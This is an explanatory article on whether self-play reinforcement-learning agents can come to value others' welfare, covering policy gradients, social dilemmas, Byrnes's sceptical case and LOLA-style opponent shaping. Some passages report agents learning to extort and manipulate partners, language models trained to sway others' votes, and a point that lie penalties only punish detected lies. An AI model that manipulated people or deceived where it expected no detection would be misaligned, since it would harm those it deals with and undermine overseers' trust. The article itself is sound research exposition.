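# Can self-play reinforcement learning agents come to value the welfare of others?

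## Self-play, reward and the meaning of valuing another's welfare

In self-play, an artificial agent trains with or against copies of itself, past versions of itself, or other agents that are training alongside it. Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Programs trained by self-play surpassed human experts at Go and chess, and researchers have since applied the method to poker, video games and language models. Most of the famous cases are contests with a winner and a loser. When the players can also help one another, can an agent come to value how the others fare, or does it only learn to cooperate when doing so raises its own score? The answer depends partly on how the training works and partly on what "value" means, and these two issues are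 easy to confuse.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. In modern systems the rule is a neural network whose output is a probability for each available action, say 70 per cent for stepping left and 30 per cent for standing still. Training changes the network's parameters (θ), the internal numbers that fix those probabilities. A reward is the number that the training process gives an agent after its actions: +1 for picking up an apple, perhaps, or −1 for losing a match. The designer decides which events carry which number. The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, such as one match, and it usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

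G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds only 0.81 to the return. Discounting matters for cooperation because favours are repaid later.

A large family of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, turns returns into changes of behaviour. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the simplest of them, called REINFORCE. The agent plays an episode with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from that moment on (earlier rewards drop out, since the action could not have affected them) and then adjusts the parameters:

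θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. The return multiplies the step, so a larger positive return raises the action's probability more, and a negative return lowers it.

An agent that chooses between sharing and keeping some food might have a single parameter, θ, that sets its probability of sharing at 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the probability is 50 per cent and the gradient of the log-probability of sharing is 0.5. If the agent shares and the return is 3, an update with a step size of 0.1 raises θ by 0.15, and the probability of sharing rises to about 54 per cent. Training produces the final policy by repeating such updates thousands of times.

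If every return were positive, this rule would raise the probability of whatever action the agent tried. Practical versions therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the agent's expected return in that situation. Actions that turn out worse than expected then become less likely (Stanford's *Policy Gradients*). Against a baseline of 4, the same return of 3 would make sharing slightly less likely. Reward in this sense is used to compute the update, and in many set-ups the policy never observes it. Saying that an agent "wants" reward is shorthand for saying that training has shaped its policy to collect it.

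### Who the other players are

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play by an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In the simplest form, one network controls every player. In Murphy's chess example, swapping the two sides' pieces in the description of the board lets the same policy play for either side. The learner can then treat its opponent as part of the environment, and single-agent algorithms work unchanged. The players can still have separate rewards. The update usually weights each player's moves by that player's own return, so when one network plays both sides of a conflict, its moves for one side get no credit for what the other side earns.

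An agent that trains only against the latest version of its opponent overfits to that version and forgets how to beat older ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem, along with the common practice of freezing one side while the other adapts, then swapping roles. The usual remedy is to store past versions and train against them too. Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from the store, while prioritised fictitious self-play favours useful ones. Zhang and colleagues give one such rule, which weights each past version by (1 − x)^p, where x is the current policy's chance of beating it and p is a positive number, so a version the agent always beats is never chosen. AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, extended the idea to a league, which *TStarBot-X*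 (2020) describes as a growing number of diverse agents that can play against each other.

Separate agents can also learn at the same time, each with its own network and its own reward. Some authors call this co-training or population-based training and reserve the term self-play for an agent playing with copies of itself. The broad sense of self-play covers both, since in both the partners are also produced by the training. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play together. In either arrangement, an agent that maximises only its own return and treats the others as part of its surroundings is an independent learner.

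The choice of partners determines which behaviour earns reward. A current copy of the learner changes along with it, while a past version repeats its old habits. In a varied population, the learner has to work out what kind of partner it has met. McKee and colleagues observed that most earlier work on games with partly conflicting interests had used self-play or fixed groups, so each agent met policies much like its own.

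Evidence about small agents does not automatically apply to language models. A small network starts from random parameters, so it learns how to treat other agents from the game. A language model is first trained to predict a large body of human writing, which includes many examples of people helping each other and explaining why, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. If such a model helps a partner, its disposition to help may have come from the text rather than from self-play.

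### Games in which helping has a price

Murphy sorts games by how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same reward. In a general-sum game, the rewards can relate in any way. McKee and colleagues use the economist Thomas Schelling's older terms: pure conflict (as in Go), pure common interest (as in the cooperative card game Hanabi), and mixed motive, where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

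Only mixed-motive games, in which players' interests partly overlap, are of much use for studying concern for others. In these games, an agent can face a choice between a little more reward for itself and a lot more for another agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent loses every point it gives away, so training eliminates generosity. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so an observer can't tell whether an agent is serving the team or itself.

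A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest is the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament of computer strategies for its repeated form in the 1980s, with the payoffs that the Axelrod library's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament* lists:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
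| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell. Defecting earns the agent 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its choice alone. But mutual defection yields 2 points in total, while mutual cooperation yields 6. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information and may cycle in other games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, converging to equilibrium would leave both players worse off than if they had cooperated.

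Repeating the game changes the incentives. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) gives two conditions for the repeated game. The payoffs must keep their order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0), and twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs (6 > 5). Under the second condition, two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other (an average of 2.5 points a round) than by cooperating steadily (3 points). Repetition also allows reciprocity, which is helping those who help and withholding help from those who do not. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over 100 undiscounted rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 104 points and constant cooperation earns 300. A wholly selfish player should therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat in almost every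 round, so this cooperation is not evidence of concern for others.

Larger games spread the same conflict over space and time. In HarvestPatch, which McKee and colleagues used, five players collect apples worth +1 each in a simulated field. Apples regrow only near other apples, and whoever takes the last one in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Cooperating in this game means showing restraint over hundreds of steps, so the experimenter can't label a single choice in advance as cooperation.

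### Four meanings of "values the other's welfare"

Suppose two agents live in a simulated field, and one has food to spare while its neighbour has none. The first agent drops a piece of food beside the neighbour, which eats it. The giver loses 1 point of reward and the neighbour gains 3. Even if this happens a hundred times, the gifts alone don't show that the giver values its neighbour's welfare, because at least four different facts could explain them.

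The designer may have included the neighbour's reward in the giver's. If the giver's training reward is its own points plus w times its neighbour's, and the welfare weight w is 0.5, then each gift scores −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 and the update makes giving more likely. Researchers call such a term a social preference. McKee and colleagues connect it with interdependence theory, a school of social psychology that distinguishes a game's "given matrix", the payoffs set by its rules, from its "effective matrix", the payoffs as a player evaluates them. A prisoner's dilemma player that counts only its partner's payoff would no longer face a dilemma, because it would score 3 or 5 by cooperating and only 0 or 1 by defecting.

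The giver's reward may instead count only its own food, with giving still raising its return. Suppose the giver loses 1 point by giving, and the neighbour returns food worth 2 points ten steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the repayment is worth about 1.2 points at the moment of the gift, so giving is worthwhile. At γ = 0.9 it is worth only about 0.7, and training would eliminate the gifts. This is instrumental cooperation. In the simple version, training reinforces giving because it raised the return, while in the sophisticated version the agent predicts during play how this particular neighbour will respond. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, built agents of the sophisticated kind, which infer a partner's strategy from its moves so far and adapt within the episode. These agents come to cooperate with each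 other although each trains only on its own reward.

A third possibility is that the giver acts from habit. It was trained among neighbours that repaid its gifts, and then the experimenter stopped the training and put it beside a neighbour that cannot repay. It keeps giving because its parameters no longer change and the sight of an empty-handed neighbour still triggers the old response. The gifts now bring it nothing in return, so they are no longer instrumental, but what happens to the neighbour may not affect its giving either. Such an agent might keep dropping food beside a neighbour that had already eaten its fill, or beside an object that looked like a neighbour.

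Finally, the giver may help for the neighbour's sake. Kraut (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, describes altruistic behaviour as motivated by a desire to benefit someone else "for that person's sake". Philosophers have long disputed whether such a desire is ever ultimate, or always serves self-interest. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, imagines Pam, who saves Jim from a burning building at the risk of her own life. Egoists hold that she ultimately acted for some benefit to herself, whether or not she knew it. Their opponents agree about what Pam did, but hold that people sometimes have another's good as an ultimate aim.

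An artificial agent cares about another if it is disposed to benefit the other for the other's sake, even when helping brings it no reward. This requires something inside the agent that tracks how the other is doing and guides its choices. An agent that gives its neighbour food should then stop when the neighbour has enough, and help differently when the neighbour needs something else. One might require more before calling this a motive, such as feeling, but an experiment could test for the disposition described here.

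Some of the four can be true of the same agent. A welfare weight is part of the training signal, whereas habit and care are properties of the trained policy. An agent trained with w = 0.5 might have acquired either of them, or a policy aimed at raising its enlarged score that takes account of the neighbour only as a source of points. An experimenter who knows the reward function therefore does not yet know why the agent gives, and one who has only the hundred gifts knows even less. The same difficulty arises with language models. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that models gave up resources to agents that could offer nothing in return, but warned that the models might be serving some larger goal, avoiding anything that resembles harm, or extending a general habit of helpfulness to other machines.

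### What "welfare" stands for in an artificial agent

The neighbour's welfare can mean its reward, its goals or preferences, or its experiences, if it has any. The last two correspond to established philosophical theories of what makes a life go well, which Cassel and colleagues adopt. In desire theories, welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied, and in experientialist theories, it consists in good and bad experiences.

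Most experiments with small agents measure welfare by reward because the environment records it exactly, for every agent at every step, in units that the experimenter can add up. Murphy defines the welfare of a set of policies as the sum of the agents' expected returns. By that measure, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma scores 6, one-sided exploitation 5 and mutual defection 2. The sum does not reflect how returns are distributed, so exploitation scores almost as high as mutual cooperation even though one player gets nothing. Murphy also measures fairness by multiplying the returns, which gives 9, 0 and 1 for the same outcomes. McKee and colleagues encountered the distribution problem in practice when populations of uniformly altruistic agents earned high total returns that went largely to a small part of the group.

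Reward is also an odd measure of welfare. If a designer doubles every reward the neighbour receives, its measured welfare doubles, even though its food and surroundings stay the same. In HarvestPatch, a player hit by another's penalty beam loses 50 points, and the experiment works equally well whether or not the hit is bad for the player in any other way. Such a result shows that one agent promotes another's score, but whether this benefits the other agent depends on a theory of welfare that the experiment does not provide.

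Goals and preferences are the natural measure of welfare once training has ended and agents receive no more reward, as with deployed language models. In one test by Cassel and colleagues, an agent couldn't run any of its computing jobs unless another agent gave up places in a shared queue, and they measured help by the number of places given up. Experiences are the hardest to study. Cassel and colleagues leave open whether language models have welfare at all. They also point out that the same act can often be described in terms of either goals or experiences, since sharing resources with a stuck agent might advance its goal or spare it something unpleasant.

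### Five views

Researchers disagree about which of these forms of valuing self-play can produce, and they hold five broad views. The most sceptical think that training on an agent's own reward cannot produce care, because the gradient strengthens helping only to the extent that it raises the helper's return. A more hopeful group accepts self-interest as the starting point but thinks the right partners, especially varied ones or ones that adapt to how they are treated, are enough to make cooperation stable. A third group argues that concern for others will appear reliably only if designers include others' welfare in the reward. A fourth thinks selection among many agents or groups could favour social motives, much as evolution may have done in animals. A fifth holds that agents can learn to care about others apart from their reward, because learning can give a policy dispositions that the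 reward function never specified.

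## The view that own-reward training leaves no room for care

Sceptics argue that if the update rule weights an agent's updates only by its own return, what happens to another agent can shape the first agent's behaviour only when it changes that return. They expect such an agent to become skilled at predicting other agents, and at using or avoiding them, without coming to care about them.

### Kindness and the reward function

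Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, has argued for this view. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says that an AI system could never found a company or invent a new science by acting at random, so some process has to find the right actions. He thinks only two processes work in practice: imitating people who already have the skill, and searching for actions that bring about a desired outcome. Reinforcement learning is a form of search. It looks for any available means of maximising an objective, and other people's interests count for nothing unless the objective includes them. Byrnes calls the result ruthless, by which he mainly means indifferent, as he is to whether a tree has an odd or an even number of leaves. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he argues that treating another person as a resource,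 like a car engine, seems strange to people but is the default for reinforcement learning agents.

Self-play agents can learn opposite behaviours depending on their objective. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by self-play, gets better at winning because its reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that if a programmer swapped the two signs, the same code would become expert at losing. Designers can also penalise something other than what they intended without noticing. For example, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, since the program can penalise only the lies it detects.

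Besides a policy, many agents learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and a world model, which predicts what will happen next. Byrnes holds that kindness cannot arise in these learned parts alone and that the reward function has to include a drive for it. In the earlier example of two agents in a field, one gives the other food. If the neighbour repays these gifts, the giver will learn to assign a high value to situations in which its neighbour has eaten, and for a while this looks like caring. But training keeps correcting that estimate to match the reward the giver actually receives, so once the neighbour stops repaying, the estimate falls and the agent gives less.

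A reward function with a kindness drive would reward the agent directly for another's good fortune. Byrnes describes one in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Under what he calls Sympathy Reward, an agent receives positive reward when it thinks a friend feels pleasure and negative reward when it thinks the friend feels displeasure. He believes that evolution built something like this into the human brain, though he doubts that AI developers have the resources for a comparable search. In his account, people also choose their actions by reinforcement learning, and a drive of this kind explains why some of them are kind. This explanation depends on the reinforcement learning account of the brain, which he acknowledges is controversial.

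### Anticipating another player and accommodating it

In an online discussion of whether AI systems might become kind by training with other agents, Byrnes said that AlphaZero would not, even if it trained with other agents instead of only with copies of itself. A commenter objected that nobody should expect kindness from AlphaZero in a zero-sum game, where it can win only if the other player loses. The commenter proposed a different game in which some agents try to win at Go while others try to make the stones form a black smiley face on a white background. The commenter thought AlphaZero would then learn to model the others' preferences and find ways to reach its own goals that also let them reach theirs.

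Byrnes replied that the agent would learn to anticipate the other player's moves, but not to accommodate that player's preferences unless the player could take revenge. He added that two parties can interact repeatedly to their mutual benefit without anything like kindness, as craft brewers and their yeast do.

The commenter is right about zero-sum games, so AlphaZero's lack of kindness is poor evidence about mixed-motive ones. But Byrnes's distinction still applies in the new game. Suppose the Go player has two moves that are equally likely to win, and one of them ruins the face. A good model of the other player lets it foresee the damage, but both moves earn the same reward, so the update favours neither. If sparing the face lowers the chance of winning even slightly, the update favours ruining it. If the other player can retaliate, sparing the face may earn more reward, and the agent learns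 to do it for that reason. The sceptical argument has a gap when the moves are tied, because training then neither favours kindness nor removes it. An agent that already tended to spare the face could go on sparing it.

The commenter also doubted that it matters if an agent's code contains nothing about kindness. TinyStories, a small language model, learned to tell stories from its data, although its training code contains nothing specific to storytelling. Perhaps an agent could likewise learn kindness from its experience with others. But TinyStories was trained to predict the next word of stories, so its updates directly favoured storytelling. Own-reward training would favour kindness in the same way only where kindness increased the agent's own reward.

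### The slope of an agent's own payoff

The prisoner's dilemma turns this argument into arithmetic. Let the agent cooperate with probability p and its partner with probability q, each choosing independently in a single round. With Axelrod's payoffs, the agent's expected payoff is

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq

Policy-gradient training moves p in whichever direction raises this payoff. The payoff's slope in p is −(1 + q), which ranges from −1 against a partner that always defects to −2 against one that always cooperates. The slope is negative for every q, so the average update always makes cooperation less likely. It is steepest against the most cooperative partners because an agent gains the most by defecting against them.

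By symmetry, the partner's expected payoff is 1 + 4p − q − pq, and its slope in p is 4 − q. The agent's cooperation is therefore worth between 3 and 4 points to the partner and costs the agent between 1 and 2. The own-reward update leaves the partner's benefit out. If the training credits each action with the sum of both rewards, the two slopes add:

−(1 + q) + (4 − q) = 3 − 2q

This lies between 1 and 3, so the average update now makes cooperation more likely whatever the partner does.

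Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used both kinds of training in larger games, including a modified Atari game that the agents learned from pixels. Under their selfish schedule, the agents learned independently, while under their cooperative schedule each received the sum of both rewards, which they describe as equivalent to one super-agent controlling both players. They found that selfish self-play alone did not produce agents that could solve social dilemmas. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating now can raise an agent's own reward later, but Lerer and Peysakhovich note that mutual defection remains an equilibrium even for agents with memory.

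### One network on both sides

Self-play with a single network might seem to avoid the problem, because any change that makes one copy more cooperative does the same to the other. If both cooperate with probability p, each copy's expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which rises all the way to p = 1. An algorithm that followed this slope would train the network to cooperate.

Standard self-play does not follow it, because it credits each copy's action only with that copy's own reward, as if the other copy's behaviour were fixed. Each copy then contributes a slope of −(1 + p), so the total slope is also negative.

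In this example, the network has a single parameter θ that starts at 0, so each copy cooperates half the time. The baseline is the average of the reward the algorithm credits, which is 2.25 if it credits one copy's reward and 4.5 if it credits the sum of both. The table shows the resulting change in θ before the algorithm multiplies it by the step size. A positive number makes cooperation more likely.

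| Outcome | How often | Crediting own reward | Crediting both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 25% | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 50% | −2.5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 25% | +1.25 | +2.5 |
| Average | | −0.75 | +1 |

Under own-reward credit, mutual cooperation strengthens cooperation, and mutual defection weakens defection because its reward is below average. But when one copy exploits the other, the exploiter's reward of 5 strengthens defection and the victim's reward of 0 weakens cooperation. Both effects lower θ, and together they outweigh the effects of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With a step size of 0.1, the average update lowers the probability of cooperating from 50 to about 48 per cent. When the algorithm credits each action with both copies' rewards, the two effects of exploitation cancel, and the probability rises to about 52.5 per cent. The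 network is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rewards credited to each action.

### Zero-sum play and hostility

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's reward r₁ is the negative of its opponent's reward r₂, so r₁ = ½(r₁ − r₂). Maximizing r₁ is therefore the same as maximizing r₁ − r₂, which gives the opponent's reward a welfare weight of −1.

A designer could apply the same weight in the prisoner's dilemma by rewarding each agent for its lead over its partner. The expected lead is 5q − 5p, so its slope in p is −5, much steeper than under own-reward training. Outside the dilemma, giving up 1 point to make its partner lose 2 would raise such an agent's reward but lower the reward of an agent trained only on its own points.

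Zero-sum training doesn't necessarily produce a hostile disposition. In these games r₂ = −r₁, so r₁ + w·r₂ equals (1 − w)r₁, and every welfare weight w below 1 ranks the moves in the same order. A Go program indifferent to its opponent would therefore play just like a hostile one. Byrnes made a similar point in the AlphaZero discussion, remarking that the program does not develop hatred or envy either. An experimenter could tell the indifferent program from the hostile one only in another game, where harming the other player brought no advantage.

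### Apples and wolves

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) tested how self-interested deep learning agents behave in richer social dilemmas. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, they put pairs of agents into two simulated worlds. Each agent learned only from its own reward, using its own small neural network to estimate the value of every available action.

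In Gathering, the players collected apples worth 1 point each. A player could also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily removed its rival from the game. Hitting a rival earned no points, but removing it left the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples regrew slowly or removed rivals stayed out for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunted a prey, and every wolf near the capture received a reward, which was larger if both were there. Raising this bonus, or widening the area that counted as near, led to more joint hunting. Some wolves found each other before the chase, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

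The agents fought when fighting earned them more reward and hunted together when cooperation did, as the sceptical view predicts. Changes to the agents fit the same pattern. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this was probably because removing a rival brings a reward only later, so patience does not always help cooperation. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the extra capacity going into whichever rewarding skill was harder to learn, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. However, these experiments did not test for concern, and an agent that leaves its rival alone when apples are plentiful may have nothing to gain by firing.

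### Language models trained on their own reward

Byrnes largely exempts today's language models from his argument because he thinks most of their abilities come from imitating human text. If they learned cooperative habits from that text, reinforcement learning would have to overcome those habits.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether such habits persist. They trained several open-source models by self-play, each player on its own reward, in three social dilemmas. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, presented without its name and with the actions called A and B so that the models could not simply recall the standard advice. In the second, the players proposed how to divide hats, books and balls that they valued differently. In the third, the players exchanged messages before dividing coins, and each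 knew only its own valuation. The models initially leaned towards cooperation, but in every game they ended up with roughly the payoffs of greedy play. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, which cooperated too readily. This is strong evidence that own-reward training can override cooperative habits that lower a model's own reward, but it leaves open what happens to habits that don't lower it.

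Reinforcement learning can also improve the social skills that the sceptics expect. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes models trained on games such as Avalon, in which some players hide their roles. The models were particularly good at working out those roles from public discussion and predicting what others would decide when they played against models without this extra training. They also learned to change other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect. Models can thus get better at understanding and influencing others under a reward that doesn't include others' welfare, though the study did not measure whether their concern for others changed too.

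### From the reward to the agent's aims

The gradient calculation proves that, in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, own-reward training pushes against cooperation at every combination of p and q. The same reasoning covers any help that lowers the helper's own reward and brings nothing back. The calculation does not show how a trained agent will behave in situations it never met in training, or why it behaves as it does. To conclude that the agent has no concern for others, one must also assume that its aims match its reward. Critics of the sceptical view reject this assumption because different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour.

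Byrnes answers a version of this objection in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. He accepts that reinforcement learning does not produce perfect reward maximisers, and that an agent may come to want something else. But an agent that wants paperclips, staples and other office supplies is no kinder than one that wants only paperclips. Concern for others is one specific aim among many, and something in the training has to produce it. If the designer rewards an agent whenever its supervisor smiles, the agent might come to want to be nice to the supervisor, or it might come to want the smile. Byrnes expects it to want the smile, citing how easily an agent can learn each concept, how close in time each is to the reward, and how well each correlates with it.

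His case is strongest for a small network trained from scratch, which has no concept of another's welfare until the game makes one useful. A language model has already learned the concept from its training text, so ease of learning is a weaker reason for it. The other two reasons still apply, but they make an aim tied to the reward more likely, not certain.

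## The view that self-interest and the right partners are enough

The sceptics' calculation covered a single round, in which an agent's choice cannot affect how its partner treats it later. Defenders of a more hopeful view accept that agents will maximise their own returns, but point out that helping a partner can become the selfish choice if the partner remembers what the agent did and adapts to it.

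### When cooperation pays

Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with Axelrod's payoffs, against a partner that cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ) with a discount factor of γ. An agent that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

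3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so even endless punishment does not deter an impatient agent.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives thresholds of this kind for reinforcement learners in the donation game, where helping costs the helper c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Grim trigger requires the discount factor γ to exceed c/b. It is fragile because learning agents sometimes try actions at random, and one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, both players defect for one round and then cooperate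 again. This lighter punishment deters only more patient agents, so the threshold rises to c/(b − c). If helping costs 1 and gives 3, γ must exceed 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift. The simulated agents reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift.

Tit-for-tat, the most famous reciprocal strategy, fails the same test, which requires the prescribed action to be the best one in every situation, including those that arise by accident. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The strategy requires the other to retaliate, but that would start a long series of alternating defections, and a patient player earns more by letting the mistake pass. A patient learner facing tit-for-tat therefore drifts towards cooperating unconditionally, while an impatient one drifts towards constant defection.

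### Why independent learners often miss it

Patience alone does not lead learners to these strategies. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners with a discount factor of 0.96. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) used a game with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. Both discount factors exceed the grim-trigger threshold, which is again 0.5 for the payoffs in these studies. Yet Foerster's independent learners averaged −1.98 points a round, where constant mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. Baker's selfish agents also ended in mutual defection.

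Self-interested agents trained together fail to learn to cooperate because reciprocating earns more reward only against a partner that already reciprocates, and at the start of training neither agent does. The partner's next move doesn't yet depend on the agent's choice, so each round works like a single-round game and the first updates push both agents towards defection. Once both almost always defect, an agent that tries cooperating loses reward, and its partner defects again because it has never learned to respond to cooperation.

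Geng and colleagues found that agents that learn from small batches of experience receive noisier updates, which can move them from mutual defection to a cooperative strategy. They also found spurious cooperation in single-round games, where agents that rarely explore can keep overestimating the payoff from cooperating even though defecting would earn more. This cooperation disappears when the agents explore enough, so an experimenter who sees cooperation should check that defection earns less.

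Baker notes that a reinforcement learner trained against a fixed tit-for-tat player does learn to cooperate, so the obstacle lies in the partner. This fits the thesis of "Reward is Enough" (2021), in which David Silver and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence. They treated other agents as part of the environment, and argued that an agent that must deal with them to earn its reward will learn to understand, influence and cooperate with them, without any separate principle for social behaviour. They added that such an agent could do better than an equilibrium strategy by taking advantage of others' mistakes. The thesis concerns social abilities, which an agent can have without valuing the welfare of others.

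### Shaping a partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues designed a method called LOLA, short for the title of their paper, that takes the partner's own learning into account. Write V₁ and V₂ for the two agents' expected returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ for their parameters. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead raises its expected return after the partner's next update:

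V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The partner's learning step Δθ₂ depends on the agent's parameters θ₁, because the agent's behaviour determines which actions earn the partner reward. This dependence adds a term to the agent's update, equal to how much the agent benefits from a change in its partner multiplied by how much the agent can cause that change.

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, this extra term further discourages the agent from cooperating. The partner's slope there was −(1 + p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating, so a more cooperative agent makes its partner learn to defect faster. Repetition reverses the effect, because the agent can make its next move depend on the partner's last one. If the agent copies that move, the partner loses 1 or 2 points by cooperating now and gets back 3 or 4, slightly discounted, in the next round. The partner's update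 then moves it towards cooperation, which benefits the agent, so the extra term strengthens the agent's tendency to reciprocate.

The agents remembered only the previous round, so each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat in 81 per cent of cases and averaged −1.06 points a round, while independent learners played tit-for-tat in 20.8 per cent of cases. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. The table gives the average points per round of the agent named on the left.

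| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns independently | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Agent uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more by using LOLA, whatever its partner does. When a LOLA agent plays an independent learner, both earn more than two independent learners do, but the LOLA agent earns more than its partner.

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent with neural-network policies moved around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earned 1 point for any coin it took, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could reach. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to estimate its partner's parameters from the partner's behaviour. Foerster and colleagues describe the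 agents as cooperating out of self-interest.

When both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape its partner without adapting in return. Later methods either corrected this assumption or did without an explicit model of the partner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes M-FOS, which has no such model and learns to shape a partner from experience alone.

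### From extortion to cooperation

It was still unclear why agents trying to manipulate each other should end up cooperating. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that extortion leads them to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player that exploits a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose an extortionist cooperates two-thirds of the time with a partner that always cooperates, but defects when the partner defects. The partner averages about 0.33 points a round by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The extortionist then averages about 1.33, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

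When Meulemans and colleagues trained a learning-aware agent against independent learners, it learned to extort them, even if it started out always defecting. They then trained two extortionists against each other. Each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both became cooperators. Agents also learned to cooperate when they trained in a group containing both independent learners and other learning-aware agents. They learned from the independent learners that their own behaviour changed a partner's, which drew them away from constant defection, and from the other learning-aware agents that extortion brought no benefit.

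A group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. These agents no longer saw anyone learn in response to them, so they could not learn from experience that a reciprocal strategy could change a partner. Learning-aware agents cooperated with each other only when their group also included short-sighted learners. Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner, and when it looks only a few updates ahead, that model still resembles the real partner, which is another LOLA agent. The agent therefore experiences both kinds of pressure at once. When they made LOLA agents look many updates ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

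The agents learned only from their own rewards, and they acted in their own interest. Against independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma, they first led their partners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the series of games. In a simplified version of the game Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, they got the independent learners to do more of the cleaning. Despite this manipulation, those learners earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods.

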